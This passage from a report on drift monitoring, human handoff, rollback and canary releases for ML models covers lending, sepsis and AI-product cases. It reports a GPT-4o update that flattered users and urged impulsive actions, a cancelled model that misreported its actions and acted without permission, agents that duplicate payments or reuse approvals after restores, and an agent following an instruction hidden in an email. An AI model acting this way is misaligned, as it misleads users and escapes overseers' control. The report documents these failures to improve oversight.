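Because it has no labels, the monitor flags predictions with high uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. It then uses much the same bound as Amoukou and colleagues, the share flagged now minus the old share of false flags, but its assumption is less strict. False flags can increase as long as the increase is no larger than the number of errors the monitor misses. In the earlier example, 4% of old cases were false flags and the monitor now flagged 30%, so the bound was 26%. If false flags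 have risen to 6% but the monitor also misses errors in 3% of cases, the true error rate is 30 − 6 + 3 = 27%, so the bound still holds.

Adapting a model with a method like TENT lowers its uncertainty overall, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer cases. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted version on 1,000 old labelled cases and reset the threshold to where it best separates the version's right answers from its wrong ones.

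In one experiment, researchers added more and more noise to photographs. With TENT adaptation, the error rate still passed the limit, but later. The label-free monitor raised its alarm only slightly later than a version that used true labels. The researchers then tried four adaptation methods on several image datasets, allowing the error rate to rise by up to 5 percentage points. Under severe noise, the alarm came within 25 steps for every method. The monitor raised no alarm on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance.

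The monitor also detected a collapse, even though it relies on the model's own uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues made TENT adapt much too fast, and within a few steps the model gave every photograph the same label. The monitor probably worked because a collapsed model also gets most of the old labelled cases wrong, so the reset threshold flags nearly everything.

An alarm can go off because the shift has become too severe or because the adaptation has damaged the model. The operator has to find out which, because a damaged model may need only a return to its original parameters, whereas a severe shift calls for retraining. The operator can quickly check, without labels, whether the predictions have narrowed to a few classes.

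For two methods that adapt only the last layer of the network, uncertainty failed as a signal under severe noise because the bound became too loose to raise an alarm. The researchers instead measured how far each input was from the typical member of its class. An operator needs labels from production to confirm that a signal suits its own system. The researchers acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

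All these experiments used images, and the shifts were visible in the inputs. The adaptation and the monitor don't use labels, so like other such methods, they can't respond to a concept shift that leaves the lender's applications looking the same.

### Updates that a regulator reviews in advance

A manufacturer of medical software may not be free to make the update that the data support. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices, and some changes to a device require a new submission. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the FDA to review along with the device.

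The legal conditions depend on how the device reached the market. If it went through full premarket approval, a change consistent with an approved plan does not require a supplemental application, according to the statute as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §360e–4*. FDA clears other devices because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, FDA may clear a plan for such a device only if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to the predicate with them.

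FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. In the December 2024 version, the section on methods covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

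Suppose a manufacturer sells a model that predicts sepsis. Its plan might allow a new intercept every quarter, estimated from at least 500 recent patients, as long as the intercept moves by no more than 0.5 (which changes the odds by up to 65%) and the new version passes a set of tests. The manufacturer can then correct calibration drift in this way without a new submission. If the model instead needs a full refit that adds a laboratory test as a predictor, the plan does not cover the change, and the ordinary rules apply. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission.

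The manufacturer therefore has to decide much of the response before any alarm. In their review *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, Ardic and Dinc (2026) list three practical demands: clear limits on what may change, validation for each category of change, and a link between planned updates and monitoring after release. A manufacturer could in principle write closed testing into a plan, but it would need to describe and validate every update the procedure might select. Test-time adaptation is harder to accommodate because the model may change with every batch of patients, leaving no time to check each version before release.

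When a device has been changed under a plan, the U.S. Code allows only the version from before those changes to serve as a predicate for other devices. Even if a manufacturer recalibrated its model for years, a competitor's new device would still have to be substantially equivalent to the original.

FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aimed to finalise it within 12 months. In August 2026, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

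If responding to an alarm requires a change outside the plan, the manufacturer may need months to prepare the evidence and get a decision. The hospital cannot wait that long to deal with wrong predictions, so in the meantime it has to limit the model's use or give the affected cases to clinicians.

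## Handing decisions to people

An operator that can't yet repair a model can involve people in three ways, all often loosely called handoff. It can alert a person while the model keeps deciding every case. It can pass selected cases to people and leave the rest to the model. Or it can withdraw the model and let people or a simpler rule decide every case.

At the lender, the head of underwriting might get an alert that scores for one town look too low, while the software keeps approving loans there. An alert doesn't limit harm until someone acts on it, and people who get many alerts often don't. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Passing selected cases to people limits harm only if those cases include the model's errors. Withdrawing the model stops all its errors, but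 the operator also loses its correct decisions and has to find someone or something else to do its work.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a system that passes on selected cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, give each case x a score r(x), which is higher when an error seems more likely. The model decides only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ:

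coverage(τ) = P( r(x) ≤ τ )

selective risk(τ) = P( model is wrong | r(x) ≤ τ )

Suppose the lender tries this on 1,000 old loans with known outcomes, of which the model got 150 wrong.

| Cases handed off | Coverage | Errors in the model's own decisions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| The 100 least certain | 90% | 105 of 900 | 11.7% |
| The 400 least certain | 60% | 30 of 600 | 5% |

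Selective risk leaves out what happens to the cases that people decide. If people get a share H of those wrong, the error rate of the whole system is

coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × H

In the last row, the model was wrong on 120 of the 400 loans it would have handed off, or 30%. If underwriters also get 30% of them wrong, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. The lender would have paid for 400 reviews without reducing its error rate. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on automated agents in companies, argues that human review should be evaluated as part of the policy.

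A system can also meet any limit on selective risk by handing off nearly everything. Saeed and colleagues tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance when sorting a customer's message by topic. Their procedure accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on the selective risk is below a target. With a 5% target, it found no acceptable threshold in most runs. On shifted data, the smaller of two models decided no cases and the larger decided 1.4%. Neither exceeded the target, a result that Saeed and colleagues call vacuous. They had too few labelled cases for a tight bound, so a threshold could pass only if the observed error was below about 2% or 3%.

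An operator can prevent this by setting a minimum coverage as well as a maximum risk. If no threshold satisfies both, the system has failed its requirements, and the operator knows it must find more reviewers, accept more risk or withdraw the model.

### When confidence stops being a guide

Most systems use the model's own confidence to choose which cases to hand off. This can work very well when the data resembles the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which an image classifier answered only for the 60% of photographs where its confidence was highest. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for only 2% of those photographs.

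When data shift, a model's confidence can stop being a reliable guide to its accuracy, just when the operator most needs one. Saeed and colleagues gave their smaller model two unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial news posts into 20. Of the 5% of answers in which the model was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong, so handing off the other 95% would still have left many errors. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong. Their full method handed off only about 40% of these cases.

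The problem occurs in image classifiers as well as language models. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as photographs became more corrupted, image classifiers' abstention became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones.

A better measure of uncertainty helps keep risk within the target. With a target risk of 10%, the smaller language model exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests when the uncertainty score was the probability of its preferred option. It exceeded the target in only 5 when Saeed and colleagues used a score learned from several signals, including the gap between the two most likely options. The 27 tests are not independent, because they are three runs on the same cases from each of nine shifted datasets.

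In these experiments, a case's distance from the training data was almost useless for finding errors, and so for choosing which cases to hand off. It ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50, no better than chance, for the larger. Applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar cases also made little difference. Saeed and colleagues compared several threshold rules, and the one that applied the stricter threshold to every case had the fewest failures. It exceeded the 10% target in 3 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger, whose coverage fell from 60% to 53%. The researchers found this rule only when they reanalysed their results, so it still needs a fresh test.

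No threshold helps with a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If rents rise but the applications look the same, the underwriters still get the same kinds of applicants, and the model keeps confidently deciding cases that it now gets wrong.

If the operator knows which group a shift affects, it can hand all of that group's cases to people, whatever the model's confidence. The lender could send its underwriters every application from the town where the employer closed, much as the hospital in the hypothetical sepsis case handed off decisions about all patients aged 70 and over. This depends on diagnosing the shift correctly and having enough people to review the cases.

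### Reviewer capacity

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a day and hands off 20% of them, or 2,000. Its 20 reviewers can each handle 60 cases a day, or 1,200 in total, so the backlog grows by 800 cases a day. After five days, 4,000 applicants are waiting, and a new case has more than three days of work ahead of it.

The lender can sustainably hand off at most 1,200 of 10,000 cases a day, or 12%, so its coverage must be at least 88%. The practical limit on handoffs is lower, because 12% leaves no spare capacity for a sick reviewer or a busy day. If the lender cuts handoffs to 10% after the fifth day, reviewers can take on only 200 old cases a day and need 20 days to clear the backlog.

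Handing reviewers the applications from the town that supplies 5% of applicants would add 500 cases a day, which the team could handle if it had little other work. Withdrawing the model would require 167 reviewers. A lender with only 20 reviewers would need a simple fallback rule, or it would have to stop lending to most applicants until the model was back.

Capacity also limits how the lender can use a confidence threshold. A threshold that hands off 10% of cases in a normal month may hand off 20% after a shift that makes predictions uncertain for more applicants. The lender can keep the threshold and let the workload vary, or always hand off the least certain 10% and let the risk vary in the cases the model still decides.

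Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out when a system should hand off a case to reviewers who have a queue. Let h be the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, c the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) the cost of handing off one more case when b cases are already waiting. M(b) includes the review itself and the delay it causes for later cases. The system should hand off the case if

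c × (1 − h) > M(b)

In their experiments, the penalty was 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. If reviewers were always available, the system should hand off any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But the reviewers had only a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round, which lowers the cut-off to at most 69% even with an empty queue. As the queue grows, the cut-off falls further, so the system should keep cases it would have handed off when the queue was shorter.

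The rule depends on the model's true accuracy, which its confidence may not reflect. Saketos and colleagues had two language models answer each medical question 20 times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. When all 20 agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated agreement as the model's accuracy incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best policy that learned from reviewers' answers. On mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the agreement-based policy was far more competitive.

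The system gets labels only for the cases it hands off to reviewers, so if it overestimates the model's accuracy at some level of confidence, it stops handing off those cases and never receives the labels that would correct the estimate. The best policies therefore kept their accuracy estimates low until they had evidence of higher accuracy. In the experiments, reviewers were never wrong and the model's accuracy stayed constant. After a shift, an operator would probably have to discard its old estimates and hand off more cases while it learned new ones, just when its reviewers were busiest.

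### What people do with the cases they receive

Reviewers make mistakes too, and their accuracy varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that hands a case to a person only when that person is currently more likely than the model to be right. On chest X-rays with simulated radiologists, its average AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a system that ignored the time of day. They exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the real gain would probably be smaller. In a separate experiment with photographs, most of the benefit came from knowing the person's usual pattern, and tracking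 recent answers added less than half a percentage point. A lender might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that sends underwriters fewer cases when they tend to be tired.

The handoff can also change how people decide. Many simulations assume that a person who receives a case from a model will decide as they would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. Each clinician did this for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the predictions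 that the model got wrong, plus a few correct ones that the researchers hid to imitate an imperfect system.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The second row shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Deferring removed the excess of unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not one.

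This was a favourable test of deferral because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would show some of its errors. Experience with such tools may reduce the harm. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

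A second problem is that the cases handed to people may not be representative of all cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three common handoff rules to chest X-rays. When the rules handed off about 10% of all images, they handed off 38% to 48% of the images in a class that made up only 3.2% of the training data.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 volunteers to classify 150 images of galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. Volunteers who saw equal numbers of both were right 75% of the time, but those who saw 90% of one kind were right only 65% or 66% of the time. The extra errors were on the more common kind. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when half the images were smooth, 62% when nine in ten were, and 79% when only one in ten was. The researchers suggest that people expect a more even mixture and begin to doubt themselves after a long run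 of identical answers. An underwriter who has declined a dozen applicants in a row might likewise approve the next one because of the run of refusals. The volunteers were not experts and got no feedback, so trained reviewers may be less affected.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people lose skill when a model makes most of the decisions, and neither measured how long people need to take over when the model stops. The lender has reason to worry about both. Underwriters who see only the hardest 12% of applications for several years may become poor judges of ordinary ones, which would make up most of their work if the lender withdrew the model. The lender could send them a random sample of ordinary cases, perhaps 100 a day, which would take up a twelfth of its review capacity. The sample would keep underwriters in practice and might expose errors that the model makes with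 high confidence.

### A sepsis model withdrawn in 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model from the software company Epic Systems that alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to spurious alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. They write that the dataset shift had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make it concept drift. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision.

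Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, add that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported that there were too many. The study compared alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

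These figures confirm the nurses' complaint but do not prove that the model had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. The committee could act without settling this question, because even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward and the hospital's routine for responding to them assumed bacterial sepsis.

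Withdrawing the model was also fairly easy because it only gave advice. Doctors and nurses were already responsible for diagnosing sepsis and could continue without the alerts. By contrast, if the lender withdrew its software, someone else would have to make its 10,000 decisions a day. Neither paper reports whether patients did better or worse after the pause, so the case is good evidence that a hospital can withdraw a model quickly, but not that withdrawal helped patients.

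### What the recipient needs to know

The engineer who receives a drift alarm often did not build the model and may know little about the business. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that engineers interview people in marketing, product development and other departments in advance and record events that could make the model fail. Each record includes the model and its version, a description of the event, and estimates of how severe, sudden and long-lasting the drift would be and whether it is likely to recur. It can also include a recommended response, such as temporarily switching to a simpler model during a brief disturbance.

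The record also contains an estimate of how the event would change the inputs. When a detector raises an alarm, the system compares each event with the assumption that nothing has changed:

Bayes factor = P(recent data | event) / P(recent data | no change)

Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants are normally under 25, and the marketing department expects 30% during a campaign aimed at students. If 6 of the latest 20 applicants are under 25, the Bayes factor is (0.3/0.1)⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴, or about 22, meaning the data are that many times as likely under the campaign as under normal conditions. The engineer then sees the campaign listed as a probable cause. The full method also allows for the expert's uncertainty about the 30%.

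The system can recognise only events that someone has recorded, and it cannot distinguish between two events that have the same effect on the inputs. Leest and colleagues tested the identification step only on simulated events, where it was less accurate when the experts were confident in wrong estimates. They had not yet tested whether the records help engineers respond better.

An underwriter who receives a single application needs different information. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason to hide the model's prediction on cases it hands off, and to explain repeatedly that a handoff is not evidence about the right answer. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mixture of cases may be uneven, but they did not test such a warning.

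### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

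These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The first date covers models that score the creditworthiness of individuals, and the second would usually cover a sepsis model regulated as a medical device.

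Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision, so a lender could let its model decide most applications. But alerting staff who could not override or stop the model would not be enough.

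## Rolling back to an earlier version

If an earlier version of a model still works, it can replace a faulty one, often within hours, without extra reviewers or new labels. Rollback removes a fault introduced by an update, such as training on corrupted records, but it can't undo a change in the world, such as a shift in how debt relates to default.

### What rollback can and cannot fix

Of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, 800 have low debt and a 10% risk of default. The other 200 have high debt and a 40% risk, which rises to 70% when rents rise. Each version of the model approves anyone whose risk it estimates at below 50%, so the earlier version approves everyone. A faulty update wrongly declines 200 low-debt applicants who are no riskier than the other 600. A sound update, trained after rents rose, declines all the high-debt applicants. A decision is correct if an approved applicant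 repays or a declined one would have defaulted.

| Cause of the alarm | Accuracy of current version | Accuracy of earlier version | Effect of rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 68% | 84% | Gains 16 points |
| Rents rose, and both versions predate the rise | 78% | 78% | None |
| Rents rose, and the current version has learned from it | 86% | 78% | Loses 8 points |
| Rents rose, and the latest update is faulty | 62% | 78% | Gains 16 points, but stays below 84% |

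The third row is a reason not to treat rollback as the safe default. In that case, a monitor that still compares new data with an old reference window could raise an alarm even though the model has already adjusted. In the fourth row, rollback is the right first step, but the lender still has to retrain the model.

Before rolling back, the lender can run the earlier version on last week's applications. If the two versions give nearly the same scores, a rollback will change few decisions, whatever the cause. If the scores differ a lot, the lender still needs outcomes or a diagnosis of the cause to find out which version is right.

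Rollback also changes only future decisions. For every 1,000 applications, the faulty update wrongly declines 180 creditworthy applicants. At 10,000 applications a day, it would wrongly decline 5,400 people in three days. The restored version can rescore them overnight if the lender kept their applications and a record of which version decided each one.

### What a working rollback requires

To roll back, the lender needs the earlier version of everything that turns an application into a decision, including the model file, the code that prepares the features, the calibrator and the approval threshold. Suppose the lender corrected the new model's calibration by doubling its predicted odds. If it restores the old model but leaves that correction in place, an applicant whom the old model scored at 10% will get 18%.

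The earlier version must also be able to read today's data correctly. If the supplier has switched to monthly incomes since that version was in service, it will misread them. Running the earlier version on a sample of current applications every week would reveal such problems before an emergency.

Before restoring an earlier version, the lender should test that version's accuracy on the latest loans with known outcomes, because its original tests may be years old. The most recent earlier version may have the same fault as the current one. If a corrupted feed went unnoticed through three monthly retrainings, the last sound version is the one from before all three. To find it, the lender has to know which data each version was trained on.

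Finally, someone needs the authority to order a rollback at any hour and to keep the bad version from returning. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other services from about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time. According to an incident report by OpenAI (2026), engineers rolled it back by 2:50 a.m., but a bug in the deployment system stopped them from blocking it properly. An automated deployment then reapplied the configuration, causing a second disruption from 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. The fault was in routing rather than in a model, but a lender that retrains its model on a schedule could make the same mistake. If it restores last month's version but leaves the corrupted records in the training set, the next scheduled run will reproduce the fault. Some controllers impose a hold after a rollback for this reason, and a later section covers how well that works.

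### Canary releases

A canary release limits how many people a bad update reaches before the operator rolls it back. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, define canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation of whether the change is safe. For the lender, it could work like this:

1. Software sends a random 1% of applications to the new version, called the canary. The other 99%, the control group, stay on the current version.
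2. The lender holds that share for a set period and compares the groups on measures it chose beforehand.
3. If the canary is worse than the control by more than a set limit, the software returns all applications to the current version.
4. Otherwise the lender raises the share, perhaps to 5%, then 25%, then everyone, and repeats the comparison at each stage.

Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the evaluation has to be part of the release process, so that its result determines whether the release goes ahead. If the result is unclear, the system can alert a person. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, suggests starting with a score of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, then adjusting both by experiment.

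Because the canary assigns applications at random, both groups contain the same mix of applicants on the same days. A recession affects them equally, so a difference between them points to the update. A drift monitor that compares this month with last month can't separate the effect of the update from that of a recession. The lender could keep a comparison group after a full release by leaving 1% of applications on the old version for a few months, though those applicants would get the older model's decisions.

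How long the canary has to run depends on the size of the problem the lender wants to catch. Let p₀ be the error rate of the current version, p₁ the worse rate that the lender wants to detect, and k the number of control cases for each canary case. The canary needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)/k ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁. With 10,000 applications a day, this gives:

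| Rise in error rate | Canary cases needed at a 1% share | Days | Canary cases needed at a 5% share | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 16% | 8,390 | 84 | 8,720 | 17 |
| 15% to 18% | 1,020 | 10 | 1,060 | 2 |
| 15% to 20% | 400 | 4 | 410 | 0.8 |
| 15% to 30% | 58 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.1 |

The test needs about the same number of cases whatever share of applicants gets the update, so a smaller canary mostly makes the test slower. If the error rate rises to 18%, the update causes about 30 wrong decisions before the planned test at either share, compared with about 3,000 if it were released to everyone for ten days. The smaller share helps more when a failure is severe and checks are infrequent. With one check a day, a 1% canary exposes 100 applicants before the first check, compared with 500 for a 5% canary.

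These figures assume that the lender learns of each error immediately, but a default can take a year to appear. The lender would have to compare measures that are available sooner, such as the approval rate or the share of applications with missing fields. The faulty update in the earlier example would stand out on the first day, because it declines a fifth of applicants and the current version declines none. A version that ranks borrowers slightly worse would probably pass these checks. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* advises operators to look for signals that are both severe and fast-moving, such as crashes, but many model failures are neither severe nor fast-moving.

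The formula also allows only one test, at the planned sample size. A lender that tests every day and stops at the first bad result will raise too many false alarms, just as ordinary confidence bounds fail under continuous checking. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests that compare counts of events, such as software errors, between versions. If two versions fail equally often, a canary with 1% of the traffic should produce about one of every 100 failures. If the operator tests only once, after 100 failures, five or more would come from the canary by chance only 0.3% of the time. A sequential test needs stronger evidence but lets the operator check after every failure.

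Netflix used sequential tests of this kind to find bugs and slowdowns in new software, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). The tests can compare whole distributions as well as averages, so they can detect a release that is much slower for only a few users.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A small trial can also miss a serious problem because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

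Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tested it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, yet no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, rather than hold it back on the expert testers' impressions alone.

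The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, so testing with more users might only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result.

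The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback. Engineers wanted to keep the service stable, so this took about 24 hours, which was still less time than OpenAI had needed to recognise the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version back first, overnight, with paying users due to follow later on Tuesday.

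Rollback suited this case because the fault came from the update, but it also discarded any improvements in the update, including changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. Removing only the harmful part would have required identifying it, so it made sense to withdraw the whole update first and investigate afterwards.

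OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with deception, hallucination, personality or other behaviour can block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight, and had promised changes to training as well.

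Both accounts come from OpenAI itself. Neither measures how much more sycophantic the model became or how much harm it did, and neither tests whether the new rules would have stopped the update.

### Reversals in 2026

A case from spring 2026 has a more detailed public record. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

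| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, with a bug that repeated the deletion every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt that limited the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

None of these changes altered the underlying models, so restoring an earlier model would not have undone them. A rollback could work here only if the saved version included the settings, the prompt and the surrounding software.

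The changes also affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its staff also could not initially reproduce the deletion bug, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the damage it caused only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

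Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public version of the tool and it would run broad evaluations for every change to the prompt. It also said it would give changes that might make the model less capable a trial period and release them gradually. Some users remained dissatisfied despite the reversals. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

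A developer can avoid a rollback by stopping a version before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). In 2025, the company had promised to treat problems such as deception as a reason to block a launch, though it is unclear whether that rule led to the cancellation.

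### Agents whose actions outlast a rollback

Acting without permission is a particular problem in an agent, a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails or paying bills. Rolling back an agent usually leaves the model unchanged and restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's message history and working state. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo emails already sent or payments already made.

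Rolling back an agent can repeat an action it has already taken. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, so it pays again. Conventional software would resend the request with the same reference number, and the bank would recognise the duplicate. A language model may write a slightly different request. In this example it uses a new reference number, so the bank accepts the second payment and Bob receives $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none.

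A restore can also bring back permissions that have already been used. In another test, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, the agent had the approval again and tried to use it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of unwanted or repeated actions across a dozen widely used agent frameworks. They propose logging every irreversible action and comparing each new request with the log after a restore, but they had not yet built the system. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a similar approach in an existing system, Crab, which gives a restored agent saved responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

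A rollback can also invalidate later work that relied on the undone step. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds a meeting time using calendar data that turn out to be stale, and sends out invitations. The software can redo the search, but the invitations may now be for a time when nobody is free. The system allows a partial rollback only if no completed later step has used the result and the rollback would not go back past an effect that the rules treat as irreversible. In an audit of 47 attempted recoveries, it allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers judged every decision correct. On one set of scheduling tasks, a partial rollback typically repeated one step, while starting again repeated 29.

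People must specify in advance where a task can safely resume and which effects are irreversible, and the system responds only to visible failures. When it blocks a partial rollback, it reruns the whole task, which the paper calls "always safe". The duplicate payments cast doubt on this, because an agent that restarts after paying Bob could pay him again.

### Choosing between rollback and escalation

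*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when an agent's problem should go to a person. "Drift" here means that an agent has departed from its task, rather than distribution shift. For example, the agent may have followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

| What the agent did after drifting | Cause of the drift | Response |
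|---|---|---|
| Only read data | A one-off mistake | Roll back the message history |
| Only read data | Still present, such as the malicious email | Roll back and warn the agent |
| Changed something | Any | Escalate to a person |

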